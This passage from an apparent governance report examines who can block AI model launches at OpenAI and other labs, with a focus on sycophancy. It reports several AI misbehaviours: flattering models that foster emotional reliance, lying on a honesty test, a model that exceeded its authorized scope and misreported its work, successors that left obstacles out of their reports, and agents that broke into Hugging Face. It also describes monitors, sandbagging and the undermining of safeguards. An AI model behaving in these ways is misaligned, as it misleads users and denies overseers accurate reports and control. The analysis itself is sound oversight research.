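An approver can stop a launch by withholding approval, while someone with a veto has to hear about the launch in time and be willing to object. The power to reverse a launch is the easiest for companies to grant because it delays nobody, but it can be used only after the model has reached users. OpenAI began withdrawing HH four days after its rollout began.

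Any of these powers is weaker if its holder depends on the executive who wants to launch. Scope matters as much, because a committee that can veto a model capable of helping with a biological weapon may have no say over one that praises users' bad ideas.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous models are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The current version dates from April 15, nine days before the HH rollout began. It tracks three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical when it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even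 during development.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and can ask for slower, more expensive tests, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could happen and how well the protections work. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and recommend changes.

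The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, meaning "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and chair, for terms it can renew each year. Leadership can decide without hearing from the group. OpenAI wrote that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot delay a launch by taking its time.

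The group itself approves the descriptions of how each severe harm might come about, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a good deal, since the group does not review models outside the framework.

The board of directors gets involved later. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". A launch does not have to wait for the committee, so this report classifies the board's power as a power to reverse.

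The ban on releasing a High model without adequate safeguards blocks a launch on paper, but in practice the person who wants to launch can also decide that the safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the new version better organized than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

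One person with final authority is easier to hold responsible than a committee, and a panel that could stall any launch might be drawn into unrelated disputes. The framework also makes it harder to overrule the advisers quietly, because OpenAI has to document the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees who think leadership has broken the framework can report it.

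None of this would have helped the reviewers who objected to HH. The framework covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. HH changed the chatbot's personality far more than its abilities. The framework therefore has no rule for who approves such an update. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behavior before each launch, but it did not name who would do so.

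### Why sycophancy doesn't fit the framework

OpenAI's framework used to include persuasion, a risk closer to sycophancy. The first version, from December 2023, tracked it alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and OpenAI could not release a model that scored High on any of them after safeguards. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. The next day, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision more favorably, as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

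OpenAI's two reasons were that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling AI-made content. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also said it was still studying how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

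The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped HH, because a persuasion test measures how well a model can change people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly tells them they were right. But it was the only tracked category about a model's effect on its readers' beliefs, and the Model Spec that took over from it has no advisory group or board review attached.

A risk must now meet five criteria to enter OpenAI's framework. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

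| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How well sycophancy fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Partly: the path to individual deaths is easier to trace than a path to thousands |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm | Poorly: the tests measure how often a model flatters |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with harm on that scale | Only if many separate cases count together |
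| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Fairly well |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Poorly: the harm builds up, and the company can withdraw the model |

The measurement problem comes from how OpenAI tests for danger. Staff try to find the most a model can do, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools. That makes sense for weapons, because an attacker will also push the model as far as it will go, but it makes little sense for flattery. Any competent chatbot can write a gushing reply on request, so every model would get the top score. The important measure is how often a model gushes when nobody asked, which is a tendency rather than an ability.

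OpenAI could include tendencies in its framework. The framework has a second list, of risks that the company studies without giving them full thresholds, and it defines two of those by "ability and propensity". One is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a safety test than it could. The other is undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving the people who oversee the model. A tendency to deceive users about the quality of their ideas is fairly similar, though OpenAI would still need a plausible scenario in which it leads to severe harm.

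The scale requirement is harder to get around. Suppose flattering replies contributed to one death a year for every million people who use ChatGPT each week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 800 deaths a year. A carmaker with that record would face a recall, but the total would still be below thousands in a single year. The deaths would also happen one at a time, after different conversations and possibly with several versions of the model.

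Sycophancy scores higher on novelty than one might expect because the criterion also covers scale and cost. In 2021, no tool gave hundreds of millions of people a free private adviser that answered at any hour, although people have always had friends who flatter them and could already find an online group that agreed with almost anything.

Of the criteria, sycophancy most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Someone's picture of reality may shift over weeks, and OpenAI can restore the old model in a day. The requirement is sensible because a company that can watch a harm develop and correct it has less need to block a launch in advance. This works only if the company notices the harm. OpenAI noticed the problem with HH within days, but it kept GG, which also flattered people.

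The five criteria are a reasonable filter for catastrophes that a company has one chance to prevent, but they don't suit faults that do a little harm in many conversations. OpenAI would need a separate rule for those.

### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 framework

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains how the company meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

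The new document covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Its bar for severe harm is lower than thousands of deaths, and includes cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The words "single incident" still make it hard to count deaths that happen separately.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other organized campaigns to sway public opinion. In each, someone uses the model to manipulate other people. A chatbot that nudges a lonely user to rely on it more could fit the definition, but OpenAI doesn't list that case.

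The document describes three tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm only for the other three. Under the rule that is supposed to stop a release, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. The lack of tiers weakens this rule because readers can't tell what level of manipulation would be too much.

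OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring what people do with a model after release. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a model that can write a convincing post about an election is also useful to a campaign volunteer or a student. The danger comes from someone running hundreds of fake accounts, which a test before launch can't reveal. But the October 2025 test for emotional reliance suggests that testing before release can work for chatbots that influence their own users. OpenAI checked the model's replies without needing to know who the user was or what they planned.

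One provision in the document could apply to a routine update. When OpenAI releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to see whether the model needs more protections or a new safety report. But the document provides for these tests only "from time to time", at the company's discretion, and a test for manipulation would still have no tier to compare the result with.

The document mostly refers back to the April 2025 rules on who decides. It adds that the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't say whether that board could keep a model out of Europe against the wishes of headquarters.

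### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026, that it would change the Preparedness Framework. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July, and because early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework so that it covers training as well as release.

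OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. On September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra under the existing version, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it thinks should come before any large training run continues. That may be part of the same rewrite or a separate project.

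The timing shows how much the written rules depend on the people who apply them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The framework's guideline for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI did slow down, pausing reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold, and it strengthened Astra's protections before release. It may well have settled on a Critical standard internally, but the published framework still lacks one, so outsiders can't check whether Astra met it.

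OpenAI did create one new power to pause activity during training and evaluation, but it doesn't cover launch approval. Automated monitors now watch the company's advanced models while they use tools in these stages. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

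Under this rule, doubt is enough to stop the activity, and staff need evidence to let it continue. When reviewers said that HH felt wrong, OpenAI did the opposite and launched because it considered their evidence too subjective. A similar rule for launches might hold an update until reviewers and engineers showed that an objection was unfounded, and give them a week to do so.

The Safety Advisory Group can only weigh the risks that people bring to it, and the staff who prepare evidence for these decisions have been reorganized. TNW's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological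 and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts have separate senior staff responsible for these areas, but on OpenAI's account Jain has the overall view that TNW thought was missing.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest written power to stop an OpenAI launch comes from an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general could have challenged the change but allowed it after OpenAI accepted conditions. According to the Delaware attorney general's announcement, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board and can require protective measures, up to halting a model's release, even when the model is within the company's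 risk thresholds.

The committee already had some of this power. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. The agreements turned that policy into a commitment to two state attorneys general and made clear that the committee can act even if no test has failed.

That second point could matter for sycophancy, because a flattering model breaches no threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the framework alone gives nobody a specific reason to hold it back. The committee could treat the flattery as a safety problem. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that its concerns included the effect of AI models on people's mental health. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings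 are confidential.

The committee can stop a launch only if it knows about a problem beforehand. It would almost certainly hear about a new flagship model. It might not hear about a change in the chatbot's tone, because OpenAI makes several such changes a year and the framework's requirement to send reports up the chain doesn't normally apply to them. The members are part-time board directors who can't try every update themselves, so they would depend on a reviewer or an executive to tell them.

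OpenAI has also been slow to write this power into its own rules. The Frontier Governance Framework, published seven months after the agreements, commits OpenAI to showing the committee material changes to the framework. For launch decisions, it refers to the April 2025 appendix, which lets the board reverse a decision. An employee who read only the published frameworks would not learn that the committee can halt a model that has passed every test.

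### The Model Behavior team

The people who objected to HH worked on OpenAI's Model Behavior team. In September 2025, OpenAI moved the team of about 14 people into the much larger Post Training group, which improves models after their first round of training on text, according to TechCrunch. Joanne Jang, who had founded and led the team, moved to a project to develop new ways for people to work with AI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company wanted the team's work closer to model development.

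The move may help the team prevent problems early. Post Training engineers choose the reward signals, including the thumbs signal that OpenAI partly blamed for HH. A behavior specialist working with them might have objected to that signal before training began. Reviewers who see only a finished candidate have fewer options, because rejecting it means throwing away weeks of work.

It also makes the team less independent. Its members now work under the leader of the group that builds the candidates they review, and that leader has deadlines to meet. This is why banks separate the staff who approve loans from those who sell them. OpenAI could have kept both advantages by putting some specialists with the engineers and having others, who report elsewhere, review the result.

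None of the frameworks gives the Model Behavior team a veto or a seat on the Safety Advisory Group, or requires anyone to answer the team's objections in writing. OpenAI may have internal rules that do, since its promise to explicitly approve model behavior implies some procedure. Without a published rule, a reviewer who thinks leadership dismissed an objection can't show that leadership broke a rule.

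### Anthropic

Like OpenAI, other leading AI companies tend to write their rules mainly for catastrophes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these companies' policies. It finds that they share several features, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. It also stresses that each policy takes its own approach, and the differences are clearest in who makes the final decision.

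Anthropic's policy was an early model for the others. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy, then decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to deploy the model.

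On paper, this officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. If a launch needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, either one can stop it by refusing. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, and the officer works at the company the chief executive runs.

When the two decide to deploy a model, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can choose a majority of the board. Telling the trustees is a weaker safeguard than asking for their approval, but it gives them a chance to object before users see the model. The board must approve any change to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

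Ordinary behavior problems fall outside these rules. The 2025 policy covered weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but thought the risk was too poorly understood to make commitments about it. OpenAI had taken a similar position a month earlier. Anthropic's rules against flattery are in Claude's constitution, and the policy gives the staff who write that document no veto over launches.

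Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind went further on manipulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, and the expected extra harm must be severe in scale.

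Google's definition refers to interactions, so it fits chatbots better than OpenAI's, which centers on campaigns. It could cover a model that talks someone into a disastrous financial decision over 20 messages. But the threshold is about misuse, which means somebody has to want the manipulation to happen. Nobody wanted that from HH. OpenAI wanted a popular chatbot and got one that flattered people. Even if Google had made the same mistake, its rule would probably not have applied.

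The threshold also concerns what a model can do, so a chatbot that could manipulate people very effectively but seldom does might cross it, while one that clumsily flatters hundreds of millions of users would not. That makes sense for a rule about attackers, but not for one about a product's everyday effect on its users.

Google gives its internal councils a stronger role than OpenAI gives its advisers. If a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model goes on general release only after the appropriate governance body finds that argument adequate, so that body can stop a launch by withholding approval. The framework doesn't list the councils' members or explain whether Google's chief executive can overrule them, so their independence is hard to judge from outside.

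The framework gives no separate role to the staff who shape the tone of Gemini, Google's chatbot. A reviewer who thought a new version had become too eager to please would have to persuade the managers responsible for the product.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model at its highest risk level, and would not release one at the level below until it had reduced the risk. Senior decision-makers review the researchers' assessments. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as part of the inspiration for its own five criteria, and flattery doesn't fit either company's rules.

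Meta's separate standards for how its chatbots talk to people show that formal approval doesn't guarantee good rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal document containing them, more than 200 pages long, had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

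Some of the people who signed off on Meta's document were the kind of reviewers a reformer might want to give a veto. A veto would not have helped, because they didn't object. A veto works only if its holder is willing to use it, and it helps if someone outside the company can read the standards the holder applies.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, included a limit on dishonesty in its August 2025 risk framework. Before deploying a model, xAI would check how often it lied on MASK, a public test that pressures a model to state things it otherwise treats as false. The lying rate had to be below 50%.

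xAI's rule is the closest any of the five companies came to a numerical criterion for blocking a launch over how a model behaves in conversation, but it is lax. A model could lie in 49% of the test's scenarios and pass. The test, MASK, also misses much sycophancy, because "what a great business plan" is an opinion, and a model can offer it without contradicting anything it has said elsewhere. Still, the rule shows that a company can set a numerical limit on a behavioral tendency in its safety framework.

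xAI has also written rules about who can change Grok's behavior without retraining it. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an employee who had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission and bypassed the review process. It promised extra checks to prevent unreviewed changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Other companies could have the same gap, because changing a chatbot's instructions can alter its personality as much as releasing a new model can. OpenAI's first step against HH was to change its system prompt.

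### How the rules compare

The table uses the published rules described above. For OpenAI, these are the April 2025 and May 2026 frameworks and the agreements with the states. For the other companies, they are the 2025 versions, which may have changed since.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who advises or can intervene | Does it cover ordinary behavior problems? | Does a behavior team have a veto? |
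|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone they choose | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The frameworks don't, but the committee could act on them | None documented |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment | No | None documented |
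| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, for models that reach a threshold | The framework doesn't explain who could overrule that body | No, though it covers severe deliberate manipulation | None documented |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | Researchers inside and outside the company contribute assessments | No, but separate standards cover what chatbots can say | None documented |
| xAI | The framework doesn't clearly name one person | Named staff are responsible for particular risks | Partly, through a loose limit on lying | None documented |

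## How later launches were decided

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release even when users liked the model. It does not appear to have published such an approval for any model since. Outsiders have to work out what happened from system cards, leaks and interviews, which seldom cover both the user data and the objections for the same launch.

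The table lists the main cases. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok 4.1, and OpenAI made the other models.

| Model | In its favor | Against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Much lower sycophancy scores than GPT-4o | Many users found it cold | Released, but GPT-4o came back for paying users |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | A warmer tone | Slightly worse than the October model on some tests of difficult conversations | Released |
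| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Users preferred it about 65% of the time | Sycophancy roughly tripled | Released |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Executives wanted momentum against competitors | Some staff wanted more time to improve it | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Better at working without supervision | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Better results at lower cost | More likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work | Released, with extra instructions in one product |

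### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. By then OpenAI had the sycophancy test it lacked in April, and GPT-5's score on it was about a third of GPT-4o's. Outside testers also found the new model safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises clearly better, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

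OpenAI kept using users' preferences in other ways. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that decides which version of the model answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. A router trained this way could learn to send users to whichever version pleases them most. The damage would be limited, since both main versions of GPT-5 had low sycophancy scores.

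Many users disliked the new model. They called it colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reports that the anger led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told him on Reddit that he should take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o as "a measure of success".

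OpenAI knew it was bringing back the more flattering model, because it had published both models' sycophancy scores only days earlier. But the May promise covered launches, and restoring an old model isn't obviously a launch. Nobody has reported whether behavior reviewers had a say, or whether anyone at OpenAI objected.

There was a reasonable case for letting people choose GPT-4o. The users who wanted it were paying customers who knew what they were choosing, and OpenAI had removed a product they relied on with almost no warning. OpenAI also sent some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. But the people most determined to keep GPT-4o probably included some of those most attached to it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. For these users, wanting the old model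 back may be a symptom of that attachment.

On August 15, OpenAI announced on X that it had also made GPT-5 itself warmer because users had found it too formal, and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This appeared to keep OpenAI's promise to tell users about subtle changes and check them for flattery first. But when OpenAI later built a test for emotional reliance, the default model of August 15 followed the company's rules in only half of the difficult conversations. The sycophancy test could not have detected this problem, and OpenAI did not yet have a test that could.

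OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day. The August 2025 protest had come from a small, unusually committed group of users, whose loud complaints could easily be mistaken for general opinion.

### Code Orange

In spring 2025 OpenAI declared a "code orange", its label for an urgent company-wide effort, to deal with sycophancy. In October it declared another to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced it to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

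A target like this affects launches even if no one mentions it when approving a model. Suppose 42% of users come back the next day, and an update raises that to 42.6%. If nothing else changes, the number of daily users goes up by about 1.4%, so OpenAI would need three or four updates like that to reach 5% growth. It could also sign up new people or add features. But everyone in the approval meeting knows that a candidate that lowers the return rate makes the target harder to reach, whatever the reason for the drop.

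Turley's complaint is more worrying than the number. He said the safer model wasn't connecting with users. If people used GPT-5 less because it was worse at helping them, he was right to want it fixed. But they may have used it less because it no longer praised every idea. In that case, the drop was the expected result of successfully reducing sycophancy, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that doing so can lower satisfaction. Daily user counts can't show which explanation is right. The leaked account doesn't show whether the memo had a second goal, such as a limit on sycophancy or emotional reliance, that would have stopped teams from reaching the first by making the model more flattering.

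Around the same time, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some of its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality such as candid, quirky or friendly. His confidence had some basis, because the October 3 update had done far better than the August model in conversations with people in distress.

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, had a warmer default tone and lost a little of that gain, doing slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance, though the early A/B evidence of a decline was weak. OpenAI launched it in November and reported the declines in the system card.

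Of all the launches since HH, this one comes closest to repeating the choice of April 2025, although the stakes were lower. The declines were small, and the model was still better than August's. OpenAI also told the public about the declines, whereas the reviewers' doubts about HH became public only after that update had failed. But OpenAI again resolved uncertainty about harm in favor of launching. There is no evidence that Code Orange caused this. The timing fits, but OpenAI's staff may simply have thought the declines too small to matter.

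### The code red memo and GPT-5.2

In early December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's models on the LM Arena leaderboard, and Anthropic had moved ahead among corporate customers. In a memo, Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and focus on ChatGPT.

The Journal reports that Altman's top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". The phrase is ambiguous, but Altman gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", which suggests he wanted users' choices to count for more. A company can climb the leaderboard with answers that please the site's visitors, whether or not the answers are better.

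According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena. The same training also produced what one person called a "wow" bump in daily users. Engineers continued to use these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

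The memo is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said after HH. In April 2025 the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but a win on LM Arena reflects very short-term feedback. In its defense, OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said that it balances feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing". This is plausible, since GPT-5 had used preference data and still scored much lower on sycophancy than GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how much weight user feedback now carries, or who can object if a team wants to increase it.

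OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Executives hoped it would give the company new momentum, particularly with programmers and businesses. Some employees asked to delay the release so the company could improve the model further, but executives overruled them.

The Journal doesn't report that the employees had a safety objection, or that any of them worked on the model's behavior. They may have wanted better writing or fewer bugs. OpenAI's rules give its leadership the final say, so overruling the employees broke no rule. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, covers tests for hallucination, health questions and deception, and OpenAI evidently considered the results good enough to launch. The case is still useful evidence about how OpenAI settles such disagreements. When competitors were gaining and staff wanted a delay, the people responsible for growth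 could overrule the staff without publicly explaining why.

### Grok 4.1

xAI launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and for once the developer published both sides of the evidence, though in different documents. In its announcement, xAI described a quiet trial in the first two weeks of the month, when it gave the new model to a growing share of users without telling them. It showed some of them pairs of answers without labels. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time.

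That is a huge margin, and nobody would need statistics to notice it.

xAI's model card, its name for a system card, reports how often Grok 4.1 was sycophantic or lied in tests. On a sycophancy test, which measures whether a model is swayed by the answer a user seems to want, Grok 4.1 gave in 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't, compared with 7% for the earlier Grok 4. On the lying test MASK, Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time with reasoning and 46% without, up from 43% for Grok 4.

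The reasoning version's rate was 49%, one point below the 50% limit in xAI's safety framework. On a test of 1,000 questions, a 49% result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so there would be roughly a one in four chance that the true rate was 50% or higher. The framework set no limit for sycophancy, so a threefold increase in it could not block the launch.

The rules compared earlier lead to opposite decisions on Grok 4.1. Under the invented weighted score, a 65% win rate adds 30 points, and a rise of 12 to 16 points in sycophancy subtracts only 6 to 8. Under a rule that blocks any model above 10%, or one that allows a model to be at most 2 points worse than the last, xAI would have had to hold Grok 4.1 back. The tests differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to change the result.

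It is unclear how much sycophancy contributed to the win rate. Most requests give a chatbot little reason to change a factual answer to please the user, and xAI had also worked on the model's style and factual accuracy, which could also have raised the win rate. A single update can make a model both more helpful and more sycophantic. To separate the two effects, xAI would have had to report win rates by type of request, or compare pairs of answers in which neither flattered the user.

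xAI didn't say who approved the launch or whether anyone objected to the sycophancy result. It deserves some credit for publishing the numbers, since readers could compare them with Grok 4's and reach their own view. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for a later model, assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, meaning an ability that people can put to good or bad use. A capability test of this kind measures how well a model can manipulate people, which is a different matter from how readily it agrees with them.

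### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back.

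Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain said the model fell short on staying within the scope that users had authorized and on reporting its work to them accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions.

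*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports Jain as saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A persistent model finishes more jobs, which raises its scores, but it is also more likely than a cautious one to exceed its limits. HH's eagerness to please similarly raised user ratings and caused the harm, but this time OpenAI treated the fault as a reason to delay the launch.

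Stopping a launch was easier than it had been in April 2025. Over the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training, which teaches a model to do what its developers and users intend, and raised the related thresholds. By September it also had a set of alignment evaluations that could block a model before its own staff started using it. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which implies that OpenAI was judging the model against a standard.

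Jain also had two scores showing that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, which any executive could understand without having talked to the model. With HH, the reviewers had an impression that something was wrong, and OpenAI set it aside as subjective.

The delay also did OpenAI little harm, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the announcement, so customers already had something new. The political risk of a bad launch was unusually high. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, Anthropic's leaders had called on companies to slow development, and Altman had backed the idea. In the break-even formula, D was small and H was large, so OpenAI was right to hold the model even if it thought the risk was modest. But the decision isn't strong evidence of what OpenAI would do when a delay would hurt it more.

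Nobody has named the person who made the decision. Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the outcome, but the news reports don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The reports also differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or canceled it. Gangwar thought a later release was still possible, but OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

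OpenAI had named deception as one of four grounds for blocking a launch in May 2025, so on that point it kept its promise. The case doesn't establish that a personality problem would have the same effect. Deception about completed work and unauthorized actions can break a customer's software or expose private data, and businesses complain when that happens, while users who are flattered usually don't. OpenAI has also published no A/B results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't clear that anyone had to choose between a safety objection and evidence that users preferred the model.

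### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasized that the models did better on demanding work while generating less text, which lowers the cost to customers. On most alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. On two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

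GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on both staying within scope and honest reporting. Its successors improved on scope but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one form of honest reporting, and OpenAI released them. So a decline in honest reporting was not enough by itself to stop a launch. OpenAI may have judged this decline smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or less serious without the unauthorized actions. It hasn't published its threshold for stopping a launch or GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't check.

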